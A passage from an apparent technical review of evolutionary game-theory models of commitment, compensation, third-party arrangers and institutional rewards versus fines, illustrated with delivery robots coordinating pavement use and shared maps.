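Nothing forces a proposer to offer the fair split. Ogbo and colleagues conclude that the success of commitments depends strongly on how a deal shares out the unequal benefits, and they derive limits on the two payments. Proposers are risk-dominant over the acceptors if:

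θ₁ < (3b − c − 3ε − 2m)/4 and θ₂ > (b − 3c + 3ε + 2m)/4

Here m is the larger of a and d. At b = 5, α = 0.5 and ε = 1, HP can pay up to 1.75, slightly more than the fair 1.5, and LP must ask for at least 2.25, slightly less than the fair 2.5. If HP pays more than 1.75, it may still be better off than without a deal, but acceptors gain so much more than HP that they displace it.

How generous a proposer can be depends on crowding. At α = 0.2, the limit on θ₁ is 2.65, because almost any agreement is better than a collision. At the threshold of α = 0.583, the limit is exactly 1.5, and offering more than the fair split lets acceptors take over.

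Payments between firms cancel out across the population, so they affect average welfare only by changing how common proposers are. Strict terms (a low θ₁ or a high θ₂) help proposers spread, which raises welfare below the threshold and lowers it above. At α = 0.7, for example, an HP that pays less than 1.15 is risk-dominant over the acceptor HC, even though a population of such proposers earns 2.5 each and the acceptors they replaced earned 3.2. Above the threshold, generous terms are better for everyone because they cause proposers to die out.

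The formulas set no lower limit on θ₁, but only because the acceptors in the model will agree to anything. If acceptors compared payoffs, they would refuse any θ₁ below 1 in the running example. The workable range is therefore 1 to 1.75, and a designer unsure of the exact payoffs would do well to stay near the fair value in between.

### Groups with room for a few

Suppose that five robots from different firms reach a building with two bays by the front door and a slower goods entrance at the side. They now have to agree on which two will use the bays. In the group version of the game, N is the size of the group and μ is the number of members that can take H without crowding one another. If k members take H, they earn:

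Π_H(k) = b_H − c_H if k ≤ μ, and (αμ/k)b_H − c_H otherwise

The N − k members that take L earn:

Π_L(k) = b_L − c_L if k ≥ μ, and [α(N − μ)/(N − k)]b_L − c_L otherwise

With N = 5, μ = 2, α = 0.5 and the same costs and benefits as in the b = 5 version, the payoffs are:

| Members taking H | Each earns from H | Each earns from L | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.4 | −2 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.25 | 4 |
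| 2 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | – | 1 |

A third robot at the front door reduces the group's total from 13 to 5. The drop is this steep because α applies in full as soon as the number of robots there exceeds μ, so three robots share half of what two would have earned between them. The same α also reduces the benefit more in the group game than in the pair game. For two players and μ = 1, the group formula gives each player α/2 of the benefit, so α = 0.5 in the group game corresponds to α = 0.25 in the pair game.

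Under an agreement, exactly μ members take H and all share the proceeds equally. The average is:

A = [μ(b_H − c_H) + (N − μ)(b_L − c_L)]/N

In the example, A is 2.6. Each robot at the front door transfers 2.4, and each one at the side receives 1.6. The k proposers split ε equally, so each ends with A − ε/k. Acceptors contribute nothing to the arrangement and end with A. A single refusal cancels the deal, and the proposers then play H.

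This last rule makes agreements fragile. If one agent in ten refuses, all four of a proposer's partners accept only about 66% of the time.

### What limits the arrangement cost

For groups, risk dominance compares the sum of A's payoffs over every possible mixture of the two strategies with the sum of B's. In a mixture of HP and HC, the proposers' payoffs for k = 1 to 5 add up to 5A − ε(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or 5A − 2.283ε. The acceptors earn A in the four mixtures that contain a proposer and Π_H(5) in the one that does not. HP therefore wins if A − Π_H(5) > 2.283ε. The same method gives a limit for each rival:

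| Rival | Proposers win if ε is below | Value |
|---|---|---|
| HC, acceptor that defaults to H | [A − Π_H(5)]/2.283 | 2.4/2.283 = 1.05 |
| LC, acceptor that defaults to L | [A − Π_L(0)]/2.283 | 3.0/2.283 = 1.31 |
| HN, refuser that plays H | 5[A − Π_H(5)] | 5 × 2.4 = 12.0 |
| LN, refuser that plays L | 5[A + ΣΠ_H(k) − ΣΠ_L(k)] | 5 × (2.6 + 11.5 − 2.35) = 58.75 |

In the last row, the first sum runs from k = 1 to 4 and the second from k = 0 to 4.

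Acceptors set the binding limit. Proposers easily beat refusers, because refusers prevent the agreement from forming and proposers grouped with them bear none of ε, while in a group of five proposers each bears only a fifth of it. But a lone proposer among four acceptors bears all of ε, and the acceptors share the benefit.

The pair game has no such gap between acceptors and refusers under the fair split, because the acceptor bears half of the cost. The group model drops this cost sharing. If the five members shared ε equally whenever a deal formed, the two strategies would earn A − ε/5 in every mixture with a proposer, and the limit for HC would rise from 1.05 to 12.0, the same as for HN. The low limit therefore results from how the model assigns the arrangement cost. Designers of such a system could assign it differently, for instance by deducting each member's share from the compensation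 it receives.

An ε above 1.05 would not necessarily eliminate proposers either. A lone proposer among acceptors earns 2.6 − ε, whereas members of groups without a proposer earn 0.2 each, so a rare proposer does better than acceptors as long as ε is below 2.4. Acceptors do better when proposers are common. The two can therefore coexist, as they did in Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' work on free-riding acceptors. With only these two strategies and ε = 1, proposers and acceptors earn the same when about 31% of agents propose. About 84% of groups then contain at least one proposer and reach an agreement.

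### How many should take the high option?

Ogbo and colleagues report that proposers do best at intermediate values of μ, particularly when ε is small. When μ = 5, everyone can take H without crowding, so agents don't need to agree on roles, and acceptors that default to H dominate. Commitments raised average payoffs whenever μ was below 5.

Applying the four conditions to each μ, with α = 0.5, gives these limits on ε:

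| μ | b = 5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | none low enough |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At μ = 1 and b = 2, proposers lose to the refuser LN even if proposing is free. After a refusal, all the proposers play H. If there are two or more of them, they crowd each other and earn negative payoffs, while the refusers collect 1 each from L. This fits the published simulations, in which proposers became common at μ = 1 only when b was 5. The fallback rule causes the loss, and a proposer that sometimes took L after a refusal might avoid it.

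With b = 5, the limit is highest at μ = 4 and not in the middle. If the costs of H and L are equal, the gain per member from agreeing, compared with everyone taking H, is:

[(1 − α)μb_H + (N − μ)b_L]/N

The first term is the benefit that crowding would have destroyed, and the second is the benefit of the low option that nobody would have used. Raising μ by one adds (1 − α)b_H to the sum in brackets and subtracts b_L. The net effect is a gain of 1 when b = 5 and a loss of 0.5 when b = 2. The best μ therefore depends on the payoffs, and it can safely be called "intermediate" only in the sense that commitments bring little benefit at μ = N and can fail at μ = 1.

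Another reason to expect agreements to be most useful when a group needs a real mixture of roles is that agents choosing independently are then more likely to miss the right number. Suppose that each of five agents takes H independently, with the probability that makes it most likely that exactly μ of them do. Exactly μ agents will take H every time if μ is 5, about 41% of the time if μ is 1 or 4, and only about 35% of the time if μ is 2 or 3.

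The published baseline, however, leaves out what agents can achieve by chance. In the example with μ = 2 and b = 5, a large population without commitments would settle at roughly 71% H-players, who would earn about 0.9 each, compared with 0.2 if everyone took H. An agreement among five proposers with ε = 1 yields 2.4. The case for commitment is therefore stronger in this group example than in the b = 2 pair game, where most of the apparent gain disappeared once the population could be mixed.

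### Who might refuse to pay?

The group model leaves out fake committers. Ogbo and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an agent gains nothing by choosing the wrong technology and would also forfeit its compensation for taking L. They say that leaving fakes out is equivalent to including them with a sufficiently large δ. In the pair game, the argument holds for the cheats they modelled. A partner that agreed to take L for 1.5 earns 2.5 by doing so, but only 2 − δ by switching to H. Proposers are risk-dominant over these fakes if δ is above 0.25, and δ has to be that high only because a cheated proposer has wasted its arrangement cost. At ε = 0.1, no breach payment is needed.

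But a cheat can do better by taking H as agreed and then keeping the money. A partner that accepts LP's proposal and withholds θ₂ earns 5 − δ instead of 2.5, so honouring the deal is more profitable only if δ is above 2.5. LP is risk-dominant over such withholders if δ is above 2.25, nine times the threshold for the model's own fake committers. In the group of five, each robot at the front door could keep 2.4 by not paying. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* does include agents that take the high role and withhold compensation.

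Proposers can cheat in the same way. The model excludes proposers that break their own deals, on the grounds that honest strategies that never propose would always do better. This is true at δ = 6, but at δ = 0.5 an HP that kept θ₁ would earn 3.5 from every acceptor, while an honest HP would earn 2.5. The published results therefore hold for large breach payments, but a designer can't rely on 0.25 being enough. It would be safer to base δ on the largest compensation that anyone might withhold, or to have the money deposited before either robot moves.

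The two firms could avoid the debt by tossing a coin and agreeing that the winner takes H. Each would then expect 2.5 on average, and neither would owe anything afterwards. The loser earns 1 by taking L but could earn 2 by taking H, so δ only has to exceed 1 to keep the loser to the agreement. In the b = 2 version at α = 0.5, the loser does best by taking L anyway, so no penalty is needed. The model doesn't include a coin toss, but its payoffs suggest that a lottery needs less enforcement than a promise of compensation. However, both firms must trust the coin, and the loser of any single toss does badly.

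### Would agents arrive at the fair split?

Ogbo and colleagues impose the fair split except where they vary θ₁ and θ₂. They build it into the group game's payoffs, which lets them ignore who takes H because every member ends with the same amount. Someone still has to assign the roles, and the members must agree on how much each role is worth. If a firm can convince the others that its benefit is 4 when it is really 5, it lowers the θ₁ it owes by 0.5.

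Free bargaining might not produce the same result. Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005) analyses games in which players can first make binding offers to pay one another for particular actions. These offers do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing. The proposers in the technology game cannot have this problem because they have only one offer to make.

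Equal shares may also be hard to reach when agents can tell which group others belong to. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2021), an interview about her book of the same name, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor describes models of populations that learn over time to divide labour or to bargain. The populations end up with fair patterns when the models have no social categories, but one group typically gets more than the other once categories such as gender or race are added. A delivery robot's make is visible, so a program that can recognise it could learn to demand more from one make than from others. The agents in the technology game all look alike to one another, so the game cannot show whether the fair split would last if they could recognise such categories.

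The game also assumes that everyone meets everyone else at random, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment*, a 2023 doctoral thesis, finds that the outcome is not sensitive to network structure. For the robots, a more limiting assumption is that H is worth the same to both. In practice, the robot with the more urgent delivery should take the pavement, whoever proposes. Compensation could achieve this if proposers were able to vary their offers, because that robot's firm can afford to pay more for the better role.

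## Should the agents arrange the agreement themselves or leave it to a third party?

Suppose five delivery firms want a shared map of blocked pavements, and each can spend 1 on surveying. This is the public goods game with N = 5, c = 1 and r = 3, as before. If one firm pays an arrangement cost ε of 0.5 to get all five to commit, it ends with 1.5 and the other four with 2 each. If all five propose and share the cost, each ends with 1.9, but a firm that stops proposing still gets 2.

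Acceptors therefore tend to replace proposers. Defectors then exploit the unprotected contributors, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, until a few proposers happen to meet and the cycle starts again. A third party could break the cycle by arranging the agreement and charging everyone who joins.

### How many members have to commit?

A group, unlike a pair, can go ahead with an agreement that some of its members have not joined. *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2017) studies proposers that contribute only if the number of group members who commit, including the proposers, reaches a participation threshold F. If too few commit, the proposers refuse to play and everyone gets 0. Proposers split ε among themselves and share the δ that each fake committer pays. Treaties have similar thresholds. The Kyoto Protocol needed at least 55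 ratifications to enter into force and the Montreal Protocol at least 11, while a convention on the North-East Atlantic needed ratification by every negotiating party.

A partial group can still make a profit, but those who stay out of it do better:

| Firms that contribute | Each contributor earns, before ε | Each refuser earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
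| 5 | 2.0 | – |

In a group with k proposers, where k is at least F, a proposer earns rkc/N − c − ε/k and a refuser earns rkc/N. Summing these payoffs over every possible mixture, as in the technology game, shows that proposers are risk-dominant over refusers if:

rc − (N − F + 1)c ≥ ε(1/F + … + 1/N)

The left side is positive only if r + F is greater than N + 1, so the proposers can accept fewer refusers when a contribution produces less. In a group of five, F must be at least 3 when r = 4, at least 4 when r = 3, and 5 when r = 2.

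The conditions for beating the other two defecting strategies do not depend on F. To beat commitment free-riders, ε must be at most (r − 1)c/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which is 0.88 for the map. To beat fake committers, δ must be at least 0.30 when ε is 0.5. As with pairs, Han and colleagues found little benefit in raising δ much further.

A higher F always makes the condition against refusers easier to meet, but it also makes it harder for proposers to get started. Two proposers in a group of defectors can begin work if F is 2, but if F is 5 they have to wait until all five members agree. In the published example with r = 4 and ε = 0.25, a lone proposer with F = 3 is 3.4 times as likely as a neutral mutant to take over a population of defectors. The figure falls to 2.6 for F = 4 and 1.8 for F = 5. The most successful threshold was often intermediate. It rose when ε was higher or r was lower, and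 hardly changed with δ. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) studied a version of the game played on a grid and also found that cooperation was most likely to survive at intermediate thresholds when cheats were punished.

Requiring unanimity has another drawback when robots can lose contact. If each of five robots is out of contact 10% of the time, all five will be available to commit in only 59% of cases, but at least four will be available in 92%. However, a threshold of four (F = 4) gives each robot an incentive to stay out while the others commit. For the map with ε = 0.5, a lone refuser earns 2.4 when the other four go ahead, whereas each member of a fully committed group earns 1.9. Under unanimity (F = 5), the same refusal would stop the project and earn nothing. With these payoffs, a large population with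 F = 4 would settle at about 9% refusers.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2017), in *Commitment and Participation in Public Goods Games*, suggest that teams of robots with different skills use thresholds, launching a joint mission only once enough of them have committed. Such missions may last many rounds, so the team must also decide whether to continue after some members cheat. In their longer paper, proposers could be lenient in short agreements. With r = 3 and ε = 0.25, they needed to stay as strict as they were at the outset only if the agreement lasted more than about 40 rounds. However, this result needs checking because the formulas for lenient proposers' payoffs still include the compensation they are supposed to forgo.

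### What changes when a third party arranges the deal?

*Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2017) has a central authority propose the agreement to every member. If at least F members accept, the agreement takes effect. Those who accepted split ε equally, and any of them who then defect pay a fine of δ. If too few accept, the members play the ordinary game without an agreement. The strategy that corresponds to the proposer is the committed cooperator, which accepts, contributes if the agreement takes effect, and otherwise defects.

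The fine has to deter fake committers. In a group of k committed cooperators and N − k fakes, everyone has accepted, so everyone pays ε/N. A committed cooperator earns rkc/N − c − ε/N, and a fake earns rkc/N − ε/N − δ. Adding up the first over k = 1 to N and the second over k = 0 to N − 1 shows that committed cooperators are risk-dominant if:

rc(N + 1)/2 − Nc − ε ≥ rc(N − 1)/2 − ε − Nδ

The arrangement cost cancels because both types pay it, which leaves:

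δ ≥ (N − r)c/N

This threshold equals what a cheat gains. A firm that skips its survey saves 1 but loses 0.6, its share of what the survey would have produced, so a fine of 0.4 removes the profit. Because the threshold is always below the contribution c, a designer who doesn't know r can set the fine equal to c.

To be risk-dominant over the strategies that refuse to join, committed cooperators need:

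ε ≤ (min{F, r} + F − N − 1)c/(1/F + … + 1/N)

For the map, the two arrangements allow these costs:

| Threshold F | Highest ε if members arrange the deal | Highest ε if a third party does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 10 |

The limits for members apply only to the three defecting strategies. Unconditional cooperators beat proposers at any positive ε.

Han and colleagues compared the long-run results for 100 agents with r = 3, δ = 4, ε = 0.5, F = 4 and an imitation strength of 0.25. When members made their own arrangements, the population spent 42% of its time in the proposer state, 36% with defectors that refuse to commit, 13% with unconditional cooperators, 7% with free-riders and 2% with fake committers. When a third party made the arrangements, the population spent 97% of its time with committed cooperators. Stronger imitation widened the gap, with defectors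 taking over under personal arrangement and committed cooperators approaching 100% under third-party arrangement. However, the third party needs to set a high threshold F. At F = 1 or 2, defection was the most common outcome, and committed cooperators did worse than proposers did under personal arrangement.

The fair comparison is between 97% and 55%, since unconditional cooperators contribute too. The third party is designed not to pass the fine on to the victims, which puts it at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues chose this for simplicity, and because compensation may be harder to arrange through an intermediary. It raises the fine needed to deter fakes from 0.30 to 0.40, which makes no difference when δ is 4.

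The models also differ in which strategies they include, and this matters much more. The central model leaves out agents that accept the deal but would also contribute without one, on the grounds that committed cooperators dominate them. But when everyone accepts, the two types earn the same, so these unconditional cooperators can spread by chance. Refusers can then exploit them whenever an agreement fails to form. Adding this strategy lowers the committed cooperators' share from 97% to about 70%, according to the fixation formulas. Using a third party still works better than having the members arrange the agreement themselves, but it no longer eliminates the cycle in which honest agents become willing to contribute without an agreement and defectors return.

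Experiments with people are consistent with these models but leave much of them untested. Han and colleagues cite two public goods experiments. Contributions were high in one where participants could make binding agreements, and also in one where a third party set up a scheme of refundable deposits, provided the deposit was large enough. But arranging the agreement cost nothing in both experiments, so neither could show whether people would leave others to pay for it.

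### Sharing the cost without a third party

The central model changes both who issues the invitation and who pays for it. Most of the benefit seems to come from changing who pays, which needs no central authority. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* also tests proposers that ask their partner to pay half of ε and do not play if the partner refuses. In the donation game, this raises the highest workable ε from 2(b − c)/3 to 2(b − c), or from 0.67 to 2 when b = 2 and c = 1. It also lowers the compensation needed to deter fakes, and free-riders must either pay their half or go without a deal.

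The same rule would work for the map. A firm could offer to organise the survey if each member pays a fifth of the cost, which would leave it no worse off than the firms that accepted. Sharing the cost had a similar effect in the group version of the technology game.

A third party makes the offer even when no member wants to. Its offer may also be more credible, since firms may suspect a rival of inflating the bill. But if the members can see the arrangement's actual cost, equal sharing gives them much of the advantage of the central system without making them depend on it.

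### Shutting refusers out

Cost sharing addresses agents that join without paying, but not those that refuse to join and benefit anyway. *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2014) compares two responses. Proposers that use AVOID call off the project if anyone refuses, which amounts to setting F = N. Those that use RESTRICT go ahead, but pay an extra ε_R to limit each refuser to a fraction ψ of what a member gets. Under RESTRICT, the mapping firms might let refusers see only yesterday's map.

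With five members, r = 3, ε = 0.25 and weak imitation, AVOID made up 64% of the long-run distribution. At ε_R = 0.5, RESTRICT made up 70% if refusers got a quarter of a member's benefit, but only 36% if they got half. The break-even point under the published formula is about a third. The formula also implies that calling off the project is better than even complete exclusion if ε_R is above roughly 3.3.

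Restriction works better in large groups because more proposers share its cost and a single refuser is enough to stop an AVOID project. At a high restriction cost (ε_R = 2), refusers dominated in small groups and RESTRICT dominated in sufficiently large ones. But restriction requires control over access. Firms can withhold a map or lock a charging station, but they cannot keep a rival's robot off a public pavement that they have paid to clear.

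Both strategies also rely on an institution. Han and colleagues assume that one exists to enforce compensation, and agents using RESTRICT pay it a fee to limit access. Agents may therefore depend on a third party for enforcement even when they arrange the agreement themselves.

### Punishing free-riders or predicting what they will do

A proposer can also combine agreements with punishment, as in the mixed strategy that Han and Lenaerts tested. If the fine is large enough, any amount of punishment can make that strategy risk-dominant over free-riders, however high ε is. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, pure proposers are not risk-dominant at ε = 0.75, but with a fine of 5, relying on punishment in about 7% of encounters is enough to restore risk dominance. At the best mixture, the strategy was in some cases more than twice as common as the better of the two pure strategies.

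The mixture still leaves agents some incentive to let others propose, because an agent that always cooperates avoids both punishment and ε. The model also leaves out antisocial punishment, in which defectors punish cooperators. *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation Through Prior Commitments* (Han, 2016) finds that punishment of defectors can become dominant even when antisocial punishment is possible, as long as agents can also propose commitments.

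Agents give up less payoff to arrange agreements if they do so only when an agreement seems necessary. In Han, Santos and colleagues (2015), *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, an agent predicts whether its partner will cooperate or defect and assigns the prediction a confidence level. If its confidence is above a threshold, it makes the same move it expects from its partner. Otherwise it gives up ε of its payoff to propose an agreement.

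An intermediate confidence threshold worked best. Agents that set it too high paid for agreements they did not need, and agents that set it too low left themselves open to exploitation. Prediction helped most when agreements alone did badly because they were expensive to arrange or offered too little compensation. If predictions were too inaccurate, free-riders took over. The method therefore suits robots that meet regularly better than strangers. Many encounters with a rival's software may justify a program's confidence, but the rival can change that software suddenly.

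### When acceptors are useful

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found acceptors necessary in one-shot games where proposers give up ε in advance, so removing acceptors is not always an improvement. A proposer in these games loses ε each time it meets a refuser, while an acceptor that defects without a deal loses nothing to refusers and gains from every proposer. With b − c = 1 and ε = 0.25, the estimated mixture is 75% proposers and 25% acceptors.

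Before trying to eliminate acceptors, a designer should therefore find out when arranging an agreement uses resources. If agents can ask whether others are interested using almost no resources, the system has little need for acceptors. If each proposal requires an expensive survey or a reserved time slot, a rule that drives acceptors away could let defectors in. This applies only to one-shot games; in repeated games, acceptors generally made it harder for proposers to succeed.

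### What does a third party cost?

The central authority in the model charges no more than the cost of arranging the agreement, counts acceptances correctly and never breaks down. Han and colleagues describe it as beneficent or non-costly, and acknowledge that a real authority might also have to recruit members, detect breaches and run something like a court, all of which would raise the cost.

A third-party arranger could take much of the members' gain in fees. At F = 5, committed cooperators in the map example remain risk-dominant up to ε = 10, which is the entire gain from full cooperation. An arranger with no competitor could therefore keep nearly all of it without driving the members back to defection. At F = 4, it could charge 2.22 for an agreement that costs 0.5 to set up. Han and colleagues suggest that institutions might compete for this business, which could limit the fees. The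 members' option of arranging a deal themselves and sharing the cost could also limit them.

The members also have to trust the third party's count of acceptances. If it announces that four firms have accepted when only two have, those two each spend 1 on surveying and get back 1.2, minus their share of ε, while the other three each get 1.2 without spending anything. If the third party keeps the fines, it also has a reason to report breaches that did not happen. Signed acceptances that every member can inspect would remove the risk of a false count. A fine of 4 is unnecessary, and setting it near 0.4 or 1 instead would reduce the risk of false breach reports.

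Participation should also remain voluntary. *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* reports that institutions can establish cooperation at a much lower cost if individuals can decline to take part. This fits the earlier finding that punishment works better when agents can opt out. If the third party has its own money, it must also decide how to divide that money between rewards and fines.

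The third party does not have to tell agents what to do. In the central model, each agent decides whether to join and whether to honour its commitment, so the system still counts as self-organised in the sense used here. In some research on learning agents, third parties have a larger role. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes mediators that recommend actions, which agents may follow or ignore, and an older method in which a central model optimises the joint probabilities of all the agents' actions. According to the paper, such altruistic third parties may become ineffective when individual and collective interests conflict sharply.

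The distinction also matters when the third party goes offline. If it was a controller that assigned every route, the robots have no instructions. If it was only an arranger, agreements already in force can continue, and agents can propose new ones to each other at their own expense. However, a third party that holds deposits can't return or confiscate them while it is offline. A group could reduce this risk by letting its members take turns as arranger and placing the deposits elsewhere. It would then need outside help only to settle disputes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that institutions may begin by trial and error and later become more formal and centralised, so a group that starts by rotating the role may still end up with a permanent arranger.

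## Is it better to reward joining, reward compliance or punish breach?

A third party that arranges agreements may also have money to spend on them. A city that wants fewer blocked pavements could pay delivery firms to sign up, pay those that keep their agreements, or spend the money on fining those that don't. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* compares these three options in the technology game. It builds on Han's 2022 model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is easier to start with.

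### Dividing the budget

The institution has a budget of u per agent. A fraction γ of it, the participation share, goes to agents that agree to join. The institution uses the remaining (1 − γ)u either to reward each agent that keeps an agreement or to fine each agent that breaks one. An agreement takes effect only if both players accept, and each then pays half of the arrangement cost ε. If either refuses, they play the game without an agreement.

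Each agent's strategy specifies whether it accepts an agreement, what it does under one and what it does without one. Each of these has two options, which gives eight strategies, and four of them explain most of the results. Committed cooperators, fake committers and refusers are the same as in the third-party model, and all three defect when there is no agreement. Unconditional cooperators accept, and cooperate whether or not there is an agreement.

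The table gives the row player's payoffs if the institution pays γu to everyone who accepts, including those whose partner refuses.

| Meeting | Under reward | Under punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Committed cooperator with its own type | R − ε/2 + u | R − ε/2 + γu |
| Committed cooperator with a fake | S − ε/2 + u | S − ε/2 + γu |
| Fake with a committed cooperator | T − ε/2 + γu | T − ε/2 + γu − (1 − γ)u |
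| Fake with another fake | P − ε/2 + γu | P − ε/2 + γu − (1 − γ)u |
| Committed cooperator or fake with a refuser | P + γu | P + γu |
| Refuser with any of these | P | P |

Committed cooperators are risk-dominant over fakes if (1 − γ)u is greater than (T + P − R − S)/2. With the payoffs used so far (R = 1, S = −1, T = 2, P = 0), this threshold is 1. The condition is the same for reward and punishment, because paying an agent 1 for compliance and fining it 1 for a breach both raise the payoff of complying relative to breaching by 1.

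### Why fines miss agents that never join

The two incentives differ in their effect on refusers. Committed cooperators are risk-dominant over refusers if:

- under reward, ε < 2[R − P + (1 + γ)u]
- under punishment, ε < 2[R − P + 2γu]

If the whole budget goes on compliance and u = 2, ε can be as high as 6 under reward but only 2 under punishment. Doubling the budget would raise the limit under reward to 10 and leave the limit under punishment at 2. Fines of any size don't affect refusers, because they never make an agreement they could break, whereas a reward increases what they give up by refusing.

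Fines work much better when the alternative to joining is leaving the game altogether. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, Sasaki (2013) found that if a penalty in a public goods game is large enough to keep an already cooperative population cooperating when everyone has to play, it eventually leads to cooperation from any starting point when agents can opt out. But agents who opt out of Sasaki's game give up the chance to exploit anyone, whereas a refuser in Han's model still meets its partner and can defect.

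### When the budget is small

Han found that rewarding compliance promotes cooperation better than punishing breaches if the budget is sufficient. When it is small, punishment can do better. A reduced version with just committed cooperators, fakes and refusers shows how this can happen. With 100 agents, β = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and u = 0.5, all spent on compliance, the fixation formulas give these long-run shares:

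| | Reward | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Committed cooperators | 17% | 23% |
| Fake committers | 51% | 21% |
| Refusers | 32% | 55% |

An incentive of 0.5 is below the threshold of 1, so fakes displace committed cooperators under either policy. The policies differ in how quickly the fakes then disappear. Under reward, two fakes each lose only their 0.25 share of the arrangement cost, so refusers (who earn 0) replace them slowly. The fine increases that loss to 0.75, so refusers soon take over. Committed cooperators can then start again, because an agreement still gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. Small fines therefore don't stop cheating here, but they shorten the periods in which everyone cheats.

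### Paying agents to join

Han also found that setting aside part of the budget for agents willing to join raised cooperation considerably under both policies. For u = 2 and γ = 0.25, the limits on ε rise from 6 to 7 under reward and from 2 to 4 under punishment. Punishment gains more because the joining payment gives refusers a reason to join, which punishing breach alone does not.

The payment also protects unconditional cooperators, which can spread by chance and then be replaced by refusers, as in the third-party model. Under reward, unconditional cooperators are risk-dominant over refusers if (1 + γ)u > 2 + ε/2. For u = 2 and ε = 1, this requires γ to be above 0.25, and compliance requires it to be below 0.5. Between these values, rewards work against both fakes and refusers, even if everyone has become an unconditional cooperator. Punishment would need γ above 0.625, which leaves too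 little for the fines.

A drawback of joining payments is that fakes collect them too. Under reward, fakes become risk-dominant over refusers once γu exceeds ε/4. This is harmless if the compliance incentive is large enough to beat fakes. Otherwise, the institution is paying agents to sign agreements they will break.

### How mistakes in joining can help

Han finds that occasional mistakes in deciding whether to join make commitment-compliant strategies more stable and increase cooperation. This is Han's most surprising finding, because each mistake can prevent a pair from forming an agreement.

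The benefit comes from testing what agents do without an agreement. Suppose an agent that means to accept fails to do so 5% of the time, perhaps because a message gets lost. Two such agents then fail to form an agreement in 9.75% of their meetings. In those meetings, a committed cooperator defects and an unconditional one cooperates, which makes the committed cooperator better off by 1. Its average advantage is only about 0.1 per meeting, but it would have none without mistakes. With 100 agents and β = 0.1, committed cooperators become about 2.7 times as likely to take over a population of unconditional cooperators as the reverse.

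A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare mutants always do worse than the agents already using it. With these mistakes, committed cooperation is stable in this sense if the compliance incentive is above 1 and joining brings a net benefit. The mistakes keep honest agents from gradually ceasing to insist on agreements, which caused the recurring collapse in the earlier models. An engineer could get the same benefit without waiting for faults by occasionally withholding an agreement and checking that agents don't trust each other anyway. The pair would lose the gain from cooperating in each test, so tests should be rare.

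### Does the same hold when agents must take different roles?

In the technology game, agents that keep an agreement take different technologies and share the proceeds equally. The most dangerous fake accepts the agreement, takes the high option H and withholds the compensation. Committed agents are risk-dominant over it if:

(1 − γ)u > (2a + b − 3c)/4

With α = 0.5, the two versions of the game compare with the Prisoner's Dilemma as follows:

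| Game | Gain per agent from a costless agreement | Compliance incentive needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Technology game, b = 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Technology game, b = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The gain is the same in all three games, so the limits on ε against refusers that defect or play H are the same too. The games differ in how tempting it is to cheat. Before the arrangement cost, a fake that takes H and keeps the money earns 5 instead of 3 when b = 5, but only 2 instead of 1.5 when b = 2.

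Ogbo and colleagues used a payoff matrix in which H is dominant when b = 5, while an agent already has a reason to choose differently from its rival when b = 2. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* uses the same matrix but describes the two games the wrong way round, calling b = 5 the one with strong baseline incentives to coordinate and b = 2 the less favourable one.

This correction makes the published results much easier to understand. With u = 1 and ε = 1, coordination stayed low at every γ when b = 5. One explanation is that a budget of 1 can't supply the incentive of 1.5 needed to deter fakes. This is simpler than the paper's explanation, that rewarding participation adds little where coordination is already attractive. When b = 2, rewards kept coordination close to its maximum until γ passed 0.9.

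Refusers also explain why coordination held up to a higher α under reward than under punishment. Some committed agents play L when there is no agreement, and refusers that play H can exploit them, much as defectors exploit unconditional cooperators. For b = 2, u = 1 and γ = 0, these committed agents are risk-dominant over the refusers up to α = 0.67 under reward but only up to 0.33 under punishment. In the published curves, coordination held up until about 0.7 under reward and fell sharply after 0.4 under punishment. At α = 0.5, punishment protects these agents only if γ is above 0.25, which fits the finding that results under punishment improved with γ up to about 0.6.

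### Are rewards consistently better?

The paper's abstract states that rewards consistently produce more coordination than punishment, and the version published in December 2025 keeps this claim. It is accurate for the simulations in which the whole budget goes on compliance. Once part of the budget goes on joining, the paper's own comparisons are mixed:

| Game | Largest lead for reward | Largest lead for punishment |
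|---|---|---|
| b = 5 | 0.015, at u ≈ 0.6 and γ ≈ 0.1 | 0.075, at u ≈ 0.9 and γ ≈ 0.3 |
| b = 2 | 0.31, at u ≈ 1.0 and γ ≈ 0.1 | 0.11, at u ≈ 0.9 and γ ≈ 0.6 |

The leads are differences in the frequency of coordination, so 0.31 means 31 percentage points. When b = 5, punishment did better at most of the moderate allocations. The paper reports this in its results but not in its abstract.

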